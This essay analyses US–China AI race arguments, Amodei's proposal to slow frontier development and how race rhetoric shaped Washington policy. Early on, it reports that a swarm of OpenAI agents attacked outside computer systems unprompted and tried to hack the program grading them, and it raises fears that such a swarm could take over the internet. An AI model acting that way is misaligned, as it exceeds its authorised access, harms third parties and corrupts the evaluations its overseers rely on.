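Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, as Mok (2026) recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first major stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Four days later, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

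Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked to, attacked computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to hack into the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

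He proposed three steps, which did not include a halt to training:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have, so that they can check its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

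Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, summarises Amodei's view of the prospects for the third step. Amodei thought a ban on using AI to make biological weapons was feasible, but that it would be hard to give any real power to a global body that tested models before release. He thought a speed limit on self-improving AI, modelled on the American-Soviet arms treaties, was just about possible, and that a full pause was unlikely any time soon.

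In the second step, American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese ones, so Amodei also wanted Washington to keep that lead as large as possible. He asked it to deny China advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and the theft of models. This turns Aschenbrenner's argument into a policy of using export controls to extend the lead, so that companies have more time to work on safety.

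The American lead looks too short for the alignment work Amodei wants. He wrote in September that "an extra year or two" of this work before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. In November, he estimated that the American lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The extra time he wants is therefore one to four times as long as the lead. Tighter export controls might lengthen the lead somewhat. China might also slow down when American companies do, if it depends on copying them. Otherwise the plan depends on the third step, which Amodei considers the hardest.

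Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" and could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, for how long, and who would build the drones. He also points out that Amodei fears AI escaping human control, yet assumes the Chinese state would keep control of it.

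Amodei's evidence also weakens his claim that American companies are more careful than Chinese ones. The swarm that alarmed him belonged to an American company, and he says that similar, less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese companies could still be less careful. But if the difference is small, an American lead does much less for safety than he assumes.

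### Who agreed to slow down

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) records that Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, also supported the proposal, and Parekh names the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft as supporters too.

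Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, had argued against slowing down two days before the essay appeared. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. President Trump answered that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

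As that last reaction shows, the restrictions that would protect the American lead in the plan's second step give China a reason to distrust the third. Amodei could reply that China distrusts American intentions anyway, and that a government has little bargaining power without something to offer or withhold.

Agreeing to slow down together requires much less sacrifice than slowing down alone, since everyone keeps their place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei made his proposal. Karpf welcomes the warning about commercial competition but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. The endorsements show that several chief executives would accept a common limit, or at least want to seem willing, but not that any of them would give up a lead.

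In October, Amodei said Anthropic had already done so by holding back its model Mythos for four months, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. Holding back a model costs a company revenue but need not slow development, because the company can still use the model in its own research. Its commercial lead can then shrink while its technical lead grows.

### What a six-week delay costs

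The clearest case came in a November 30 sequel to the September essay. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

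In calendar time, a six-week delay is 15% of a nine-month lead over China and 23% of a six-month one. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 1% of such a lead. The group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The two figures differ so much because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. During the six weeks, its staff can keep using existing models to look for better methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. The company loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during those weeks.

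A simple calculation, much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model, shows how small that loss can be. Suppose the new model would make research faster by a fraction g. Getting it 42 days late then delays every later milestone by

42 × g / (1 + g) days.

If the new model speeds up research by 5%, the company loses two days, and at 8% it loses about three. If the model made research 50% faster, the company would lose two weeks. It would lose the full six weeks only if research couldn't continue at all without the new model. The same decision could therefore set the company back much further in a year or two, if each new model brings a larger jump in research speed.

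The calculation is about one company, but the American lead over China depends on whichever American company is in front. If OpenAI is level with Anthropic, Anthropic can wait without shrinking the national lead. If Anthropic is a month ahead of OpenAI, a complete six-week standstill would shorten the national lead by at most a month, because OpenAI would then be in front. The same standstill would leave Anthropic two weeks behind OpenAI. A company that slows down alone bears nearly all the commercial losses, and it can't use up much of the national lead even if it wants to.

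One company's lead can't make the country much safer. Six more weeks of work may make Anthropic's next model safer, but they don't delay the models other companies are training. This is why Amodei's second step needs all the companies in democracies to act together, and why Aschenbrenner's argument works better for a single national project than for several competing firms.

Anthropic's decision could be worthwhile even though the modelled delay was short, because its purpose was to improve a particular model's alignment and security. If the company got six weeks of useful safety work and lost only two or three days of progress, that was a good trade. The security work could even protect the lead. If theft of the model would erase a nine-month advantage, reducing the chance of theft by one percentage point would save 2.7 days on average, about as long as the modelled delay.

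Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly argues that safety measures in general affect the race so little that nobody can be sure whether they help or hurt the American position. If that is right, a country doesn't need a large lead to adopt them, and "we must get ahead first" is a poor reason for delaying them.

Anthropic's sequel also describes a precaution that would use up much more of a lead. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version as an experiment. Unlike a single late training run, the wait would recur with each new model, and it would directly delay the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research.

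Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These medians are very uncertain, and they come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. If every American company followed the longer wait and China did not, the delay to the second milestone would use up between 29% of a 12-month lead and 83% of a 6-month lead.

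Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei still rejects a full pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz supports the precautions but objects that Anthropic's own progress pushes others to race. He also notes that Amodei admits a company could raise the industry's standards from second place.

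How much a lead matters to safety therefore depends on how long the necessary work takes. If it takes a few weeks, almost any competitor can take that long. If it takes four months, a country can do it alone with a six-month lead but not with a two-month lead, and Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest in this case. Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, even with AI doing some of the research. Nobody now credits the United States with a lead that long, so if his estimate is right, even the leading country would probably need an agreement with its rival.

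## Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The case for an American race is strongest if China will race whatever the United States does. Racing would mean trying to reach superintelligence before the United States and giving up other things to do it, such as safety or China's current spending on putting AI into factories. A country can want the best AI without doing this. Chinese companies are only months behind the American leaders, and the government wants China to be strong in AI, but both could be true of a country with no interest in superintelligence.

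### What the Chinese state says and funds

China's national plans are mostly about using AI. The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, calls for fully implementing the "AI Plus" initiative (People's Daily, *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy*, 2026). In November, officials of the state planning commission said this meant spreading AI across industries to find new sources of growth (China Daily, *Use of AI to expand across industries*, 2026). The state broadcaster CCTV (2026) reported that practical applications would lead technical innovation. The commission will start with dangerous and tedious work in mining, at heights and in disaster relief.

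President Xi Jinping has talked about AI in much the same way. In his July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference, he set out four principles: open innovation, security, cultural diversity and global governance. None of them was about reaching AGI or beating the United States, and under the second he called for AI to stay "always under human control". In November, he encouraged "the broad application of AI" in remarks to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. These speeches are weak evidence on their own, because a president hosting foreign guests would be unlikely to announce that his country was racing for dominance. The plans are stronger evidence, because ministries have to carry them out.

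The government's older targets were also ordinary. Garrison Lovely points out in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that China's 2017 AI plan aimed for an industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. That suggests normal industrial growth, whereas some forecasters think AGI could more than double income per person in a single year. In his July speech, Xi said China's "core smart economy industries" were already worth at least 1 trillion yuan. If he was counting roughly the same industries, China reached its target four years early. But the target was set before ChatGPT, so it reveals little about what Chinese leaders expect from AI now.

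In late September 2026, China's science minister, Yin Hejun, named "AI scientist platforms" and advanced chips among the government's research priorities, according to ChinaTechNews's *China Unveils Massive '15th Five-Year Plan' Strategy* (2026). This might suggest that China is racing to superintelligence, because AI that does scientific research could also help to improve AI. However, the same programme covers nuclear fusion, crop breeding and deep-sea exploration, so it looks more like a broad science policy than a crash project.

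China is competing with the United States, mainly for markets and influence. In *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, Ma (2026) took Xi's appearance at the July conference as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. Osaji argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (2026) that China seeks dominance by getting other countries to use its cheap, downloadable models. At home, officials want AI to be widely used in ways they can monitor and steer, according to VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026).

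The Communist Party has also begun to discuss superhuman AI more openly. In mid-November, an article in its theory journal, Qiushi, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflicted with people's expectations and threatened human survival. The LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considered this the strongest language on the danger yet in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may express only the journal's view. Still, it weakens the claim that nobody important in China takes superintelligence seriously. A government that takes it seriously might decide to race, but might also become more interested in an agreement.

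### What Chinese companies are aiming at

Chinese companies are more ambitious than the national plans, and the leaders of some now talk openly about automated AI research. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that repeatedly improves itself "a very plain idea".

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) recalls that several experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI was coming and would matter enormously. jacquesthibs now has the impression that Chinese companies are AGI-pilled but not yet convinced about superintelligence, and adds that this could change quickly.

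If a Chinese company automates its research and loses control of the result, the disaster is the same whether or not the government wanted superintelligence. But whether China would accept a limit on AI development depends more on the government's aims than on the companies', because the government can order companies to stop.

A shortage of chips may also hide how ambitious the companies are. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' focus on other kinds of progress partly to Beijing's policies and partly to constraints on the industry. A company without enough chips to train the largest models has good reason to make cheap ones whatever its ambitions, so the emphasis on cheap models doesn't show that Chinese companies would pass up the chance to build superintelligence.

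Moonshot, one of the leading Chinese developers, recently removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model less useful to criminals, and accepted a worse test score as a result. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese companies take no precautions.

But Moonshot published the model's weights, so other people can try to train the missing skills back in, and Moonshot can't take the model back. A precaution against criminals is also weak evidence of whether a company would slow its research for fear of losing control of its own AI.

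### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on race rhetoric, concludes in his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the narrative of China racing to superintelligence, and to lasting dominance through it, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this conclusion.

Ó hÉigeartaigh gave much of the evidence in an earlier essay with the researcher Kristy Loke, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, 2025). The essay reported that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and saw current methods as promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and it was unclear whether they even wanted it. The government was trying to supply computing power and data to both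 large and small companies, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that there is a race to AGI, but they think American companies are racing each other and using the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it, including when they lobby against regulation. They also dispute the claim that China has little interest in controlling AI. Its government had been working on a general AI law since 2023, and in 2025 it supported the launch of a Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Some of China's AI rules exist to censor political speech, so the number of rules is a poor measure of how much the government worries about losing control of AI, but the rules do show that it will burden its own companies when it has a reason to.

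Rendall and colleagues broadly agree. They see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They think some Americans who promote the race narrative probably believe it, while others may be practicing threat inflation, presenting a rival as more capable or hostile than the evidence supports.

American companies would have the same commercial reasons to warn about China if China really were racing, so those reasons don't show whether the claim is true. Ó hÉigeartaigh's more persuasive argument is that nobody has found a Chinese state project to build superintelligence.

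The strength of that evidence depends on how likely outsiders would be to find such a project. The Chinese state is secretive, and outsiders would see no sign of a well-hidden programme. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 20% chance that one exists. If outsiders would have had a 50% chance of noticing it by now, their failure to find anything should lower the analyst's estimate to about 11%. If they would have had only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. If Katzke and Futerman are right that such a project would be very hard to hide, the lack of evidence should lower the estimate substantially.

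Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore strong against the claim that the Chinese state is racing for superintelligence and world domination, but weaker against the claim that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI with the state's approval. The 2025 essay also predates the statements by Zhipu, Tencent and Qiushi.

### How far behind China is

In June 2026, David Sacks estimated that the United States led China by six to nine months and warned that it could lose that lead through too much regulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Researchers who measure the lead usually compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so this comparison roughly indicates the gap between the countries.

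The results depend on how researchers make the comparison:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the score of an open-weight model on an index of general ability. He then looks back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.
- The research organisation Epoch AI uses its own index, which combines many tests, and averages the lag since January 2026.
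- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Since that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, open ones are about 4.4 months behind.
- *How far behind are open models?* (2026) uses 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.
- Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks only at hacking and related skills.

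| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks | The United States and China | 6–9 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out on November 4 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
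| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| Barry | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |

The most important difference is probably between public and private tests. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests may make a trailing company look closer to the leader than it is. The lag on private tests is slightly longer than Sacks's figure.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Raschka's lag for Kimi grew by 29 days over a 29-day period because time passed and the model didn't change. The lag will shrink suddenly when a better open-weight model comes out. Politicians can therefore make the gap look smaller by quoting the figure from release day, or larger by waiting a month.

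Comparing open models with closed ones can also mislead. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out, so a gap between open and closed models is not necessarily a gap between China and the United States. These measurements also exclude unreleased models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the best unreleased American model is three months ahead of the best released one, and Chinese companies have released their best models, a measured gap of three months is really six.

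Most signs suggest that the gap narrowed in 2026. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the newsletter Interconnects put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a disputed six to nine months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap in cyber skills was shrinking. In Mozilla's data, the length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If current trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But such trends are fragile, partly because old tests stop distinguishing between good models. For this reason, the research firm SemiAnalysis warns against using one fixed set of tests to compare models from different periods.

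Chinese companies are catching up quickly, which shows that they are capable and working hard. They might not move as fast if they were in the lead, because a follower knows which methods have worked and can copy some of them. A country that wanted AI mainly for its factories and exports would also want models close to the best. The size of the gap therefore affects how long the United States could pause without losing its lead, but it is weak evidence of what China is trying to achieve.

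### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The United States soon had many more. The belief began with real achievements. The Soviet Union tested a long-range missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

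American intelligence had no good way to count Soviet missiles, so analysts estimated how many the Soviet Union could build if it made them a priority. Some forecast 500 within a few years. The Air Force, which stood to receive many of the new American missiles, tended to give the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted it existed, but part of his evidence came from spy flights he did not want to discuss in public.

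Spy satellites, which began returning photographs in August 1960, corrected the mistake. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles, and the true number was probably lower. By then Kennedy had sped up the American missile programme, which went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The government had reasons for building them besides the mistaken belief.

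The correction also had consequences. In October 1961, a senior Pentagon official announced publicly that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. Historians often list Soviet weakness in long-range missiles among Khrushchev's reasons for sending shorter-range ones to Cuba the following year. The Soviet Union also kept building missiles, and by about 1970 it did have more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

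Rendall and colleagues compare today's lobbying by technology companies with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. The Air Force's estimates during the missile gap fit that description. The missile gap also shows how easily people can mistake what a rival could do for what it has decided to do. Americans make a similar mistake if they conclude that China is racing to superintelligence from the fact that its models are only three months behind.

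The comparison with the missile gap is limited because Americans in the 1950s overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but few doubted that it wanted them. Outsiders can test Chinese models and know roughly how good they are, but they are unsure what the government intends. Satellites can photograph a launch pad, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it serves hospitals or trains a superintelligence. A false belief about Chinese intentions could therefore be harder to correct than the belief in a missile gap was.

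### How the belief could make itself true

A false belief that China is racing could set off the security dilemma that Arbel and Tokson describe, even if the original mistake is small. Suppose the two countries are in a trust dilemma, and each government values the outcome at 4 if neither races, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. A government does better by racing if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is above one third. An American government that puts the chance at 20% will hold back. If exaggerated reports raise its estimate to 40%, it will race. China then sees the United States racing and does the same. Anyone who checks a year later will find China racing and may conclude that the reports were right, even though they were wrong when officials read them.

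Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, wrote in the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* in 2025 that the arms race to AGI already appeared to be a "self-fulfilling prophecy". He thought Chinese leaders knew about the American idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage, but had probably not worked out its implications. If they came to believe that American companies were nearing AGI with chips made in Taiwan, they might take action against the island that they would not otherwise have considered.

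In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that talk of a race leads each government to see the other's precautions as hostile moves and to share less information. Either side might then mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. China has an interest in discrediting the race narrative because Americans use it to justify restrictions on China, but that interest has no bearing on whether Xiao's argument is correct.

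Things other than race talk could also push China into a race. Chinese companies have commercial reasons to keep up with American ones, and a sudden American breakthrough could alarm Beijing even if no American official had mentioned a race.

### Signs that would distinguish a race from broad adoption

Much of the evidence people cite doesn't show whether China is racing to superintelligence or wants AI throughout its economy. Either goal would lead it to build chip factories, train good models and talk about leading the world. Choices where the two goals conflict would be more useful evidence.

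| What to watch | China racing to superintelligence | China pursuing broad adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | A few laboratories get them first, even if industry has to wait | Many companies and industries share them |
| The best models | Laboratories keep them for their own research | Companies publish or sell them |
| Leading researchers | The state restricts their travel and publications | They publish and change jobs freely |
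| Automated AI research | The state funds it and sets deadlines | Companies pursue it if it pays |
| Safety rules | Leading laboratories get exemptions | The rules cover them too |

The public evidence up to December 2026 mostly fits the right-hand column. AI Plus directs effort towards industry, and Moonshot published the weights of its best model within two weeks of releasing it. The science ministry's "AI scientist platforms" and Zhipu's plan for a self-training model could be early signs of a race. The Chinese state is probably not racing to superintelligence now, but it is less certain that this will still be true in a year.

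Chinese companies' publication of their model weights is weaker evidence that China isn't racing than it looks, because a company that is three months behind reveals little that the leader doesn't already know, and it gains users and goodwill in return. A better test would be whether a Chinese company kept publishing its best models after taking the lead, since that would give its rivals the advantage it would be racing to gain.

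Chinese analysts could use the same table to judge the United States. They would see American laboratories keeping some of their best models private and using AI to speed up their own research. But they would also see the American government allowing Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under some conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently raced either.

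## How the race argument reaches governments

The Chinese state is probably not racing to superintelligence, but many people in Washington assume that it is. Some of them came across the idea while studying AI risk and brought it into government. Others heard it from technology executives at congressional hearings, from think tanks, or from lobbyists who wanted contracts or weaker rules. They often agreed on little except that the United States had to beat China.

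### From AI-risk research to the White House

American alarm dates from 2017, when China announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That November, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a security conference that China would catch up by 2020 and be "better than us" by 2025. The speech appears in *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. In August 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Schmidt chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

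In its 2021 report, the commission urged a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment, according to Transformer. When the commission closed that October, its leaders founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, the privately funded think tank that later ran a poll on AI with Gallup.

A second group of advisers came from research on AI risk. In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo traces American chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by restricting the hardware it needs. AI safety researchers first wanted to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI. Triolo writes that in 2021 and 2022 they narrowed their focus to China, and restricting hardware became a way to stay ahead of it.

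Jason Matheny's career connects the two groups. He researched threats to human survival at Oxford, served on Schmidt's commission and led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, before joining the White House. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan also went from CSET to the White House.

WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* reports that over breakfast in 2022, Chhabra and Matheny told Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, that they were planning something big and would need his help. About six months later, the administration cut China off from the most advanced AI chips. American officials had long tried to keep China one or two generations behind in chips, but Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, now wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

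The controls came out a month before ChatGPT, so they were not a response to the public excitement about it. Transformer reports that the fear of losing a race to AGI spread among policymakers after ChatGPT, along with the belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Chhabra now runs national security policy at Anthropic and still argues, in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, that the United States must keep its advantage.

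Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave money to much of this network, including CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accuses think tanks tied to effective altruism of using their access to the Biden White House to present AI as a new arms race.

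The funding secured access, but there is little sign that it led recipients to share one opinion. RAND also published Fearon's argument that AGI would not bring sudden military dominance, and a model of when two countries can both hold back. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer, a leading critic of the race narrative.

President Trump's advisers came mostly from business. David Sacks had invested in Palantir, which sells software to armed forces. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies training data and military AI. Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

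### Essays, hearings and submissions

Two 2024 essays, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, helped spread the argument beyond specialists. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that, according to Transformer, manages more than $1.5 billion and mainly invests in energy, chips and data centres. Amodei's essay proposed an "entente" of democracies that would advance AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and share the economic benefits with authoritarian countries that became democratic. He credited the strategy to a draft from RAND.

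Executives had been making a simpler version of the argument to Congress for years. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The Intercept (2019) described the threat of Chinese competition as a shield that Facebook and Google used against regulation.

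China could also serve as an example of too much regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the congressional "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024 and identifies a theme it calls AI nationalism, the belief that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests. At one hearing, Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, warned legislators against adopting China's state-driven approach to regulation. His warning seems to contradict the argument that China is winning because it leaves its companies alone.

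By 2025 Republicans and Democrats were using much the same language. After DeepSeek released R1 in January, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told the chamber that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked at the hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

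Companies also made the argument in writing. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission to the government on its AI Action Plan, and China came up in every proposal. OpenAI cited beating China as a reason to build data centres faster, put more AI into government offices, and relax copyright restrictions on training data.

In August 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political committee that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. It said it would oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In May 2026, WIRED reported that a linked non-profit, Build American AI, was running a campaign to promote AI and stoke fears about China. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, retells that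 story.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

Congress set up the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study relations between the two countries. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, describes it as well respected in Washington. On November 19, 2024, the commission published its *2024 Report to Congress*, with 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI.

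The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Defense Secretary to give AI supplies the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which moves an order ahead of other customers' orders. Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the commission did not set out a specific investment strategy.

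Members from both sides of the bipartisan commission defended the idea in public. Jacob Helberg, an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Michael Kuiken, who had been Schumer's national security adviser, made the case to Axios (2025) the following February.

Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, looked for the evidence behind Helberg's statement. The report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but he found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He found no evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment.

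Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI a "closed model", although it is a company. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people that would also surpass the sharpest minds at every task, so it is unclear what the programme was meant to build. These mistakes suggest that few AI specialists checked the recommendation closely, though they do not make it wrong.

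The missing evidence about China is the more serious fault, though the case for the programme did not depend entirely on that evidence. Kuiken told Axios that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to be the "first mover". If the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance, hurrying might make sense even against a rival that had not yet started. But the commission would then have needed good evidence that a lead would last, and a plan for controlling the system. Lovely points out that it had no such plan.

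Congress does not appear to have created the programme by early December 2026. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres anyway, so part of what the commission wanted happened without the programme. Helberg later became an under secretary of state. The recommendation also gave opponents of racing a specific proposal to criticise, as Katzke and Futerman did in *The Manhattan Trap* a month later. The recommendation's main effect may have been to make a state race to AGI an ordinary subject of debate in Washington, but this is a guess, since Aschenbrenner and others had been arguing for one since the summer.

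### What the investigations found

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies and investors have used the race narrative since 2017. The Transformer investigation, which one of the four wrote largely from the same research, illustrates the method by matching public statements, such as advertisements, essays, testimony and submissions, with what each speaker wanted from government, then comparing the claims about China with Chinese plans and spending.

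The four researchers find that the industry used the narrative to promote a wide range of policies, including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. They also find the picture of China unreliable, partly because the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led push for AGI on the American model would require.

This method is good at showing who made the argument and what they stood to gain, but less good at showing how much difference it made. Collecting cases in which companies mentioned China can't show how often they lobbied without doing so, or what officials would have done if nobody had mentioned China.

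The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) documents the use of race claims against particular laws. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, photographed in 2018, included a prepared answer that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that several competition bills threatened national security. It complained, for example, that a bill restricting mergers would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals.

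Twelve former security officials then signed a letter making a similar case. Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. Their complaint about mergers could still be correct despite these ties. But the Biden administration rejected the general argument in its 2021 order on competition, which held that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. China, meanwhile, was getting tougher on its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent.

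A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument about privacy, objecting that a federal privacy bill could make American companies less competitive in a "global race with China". This argument depends on the assumption that Chinese companies can use personal data freely. AI Now points to China's growing body of data protection law, but accepts that these laws may be inadequate or poorly enforced and that the Chinese state watches its citizens closely.

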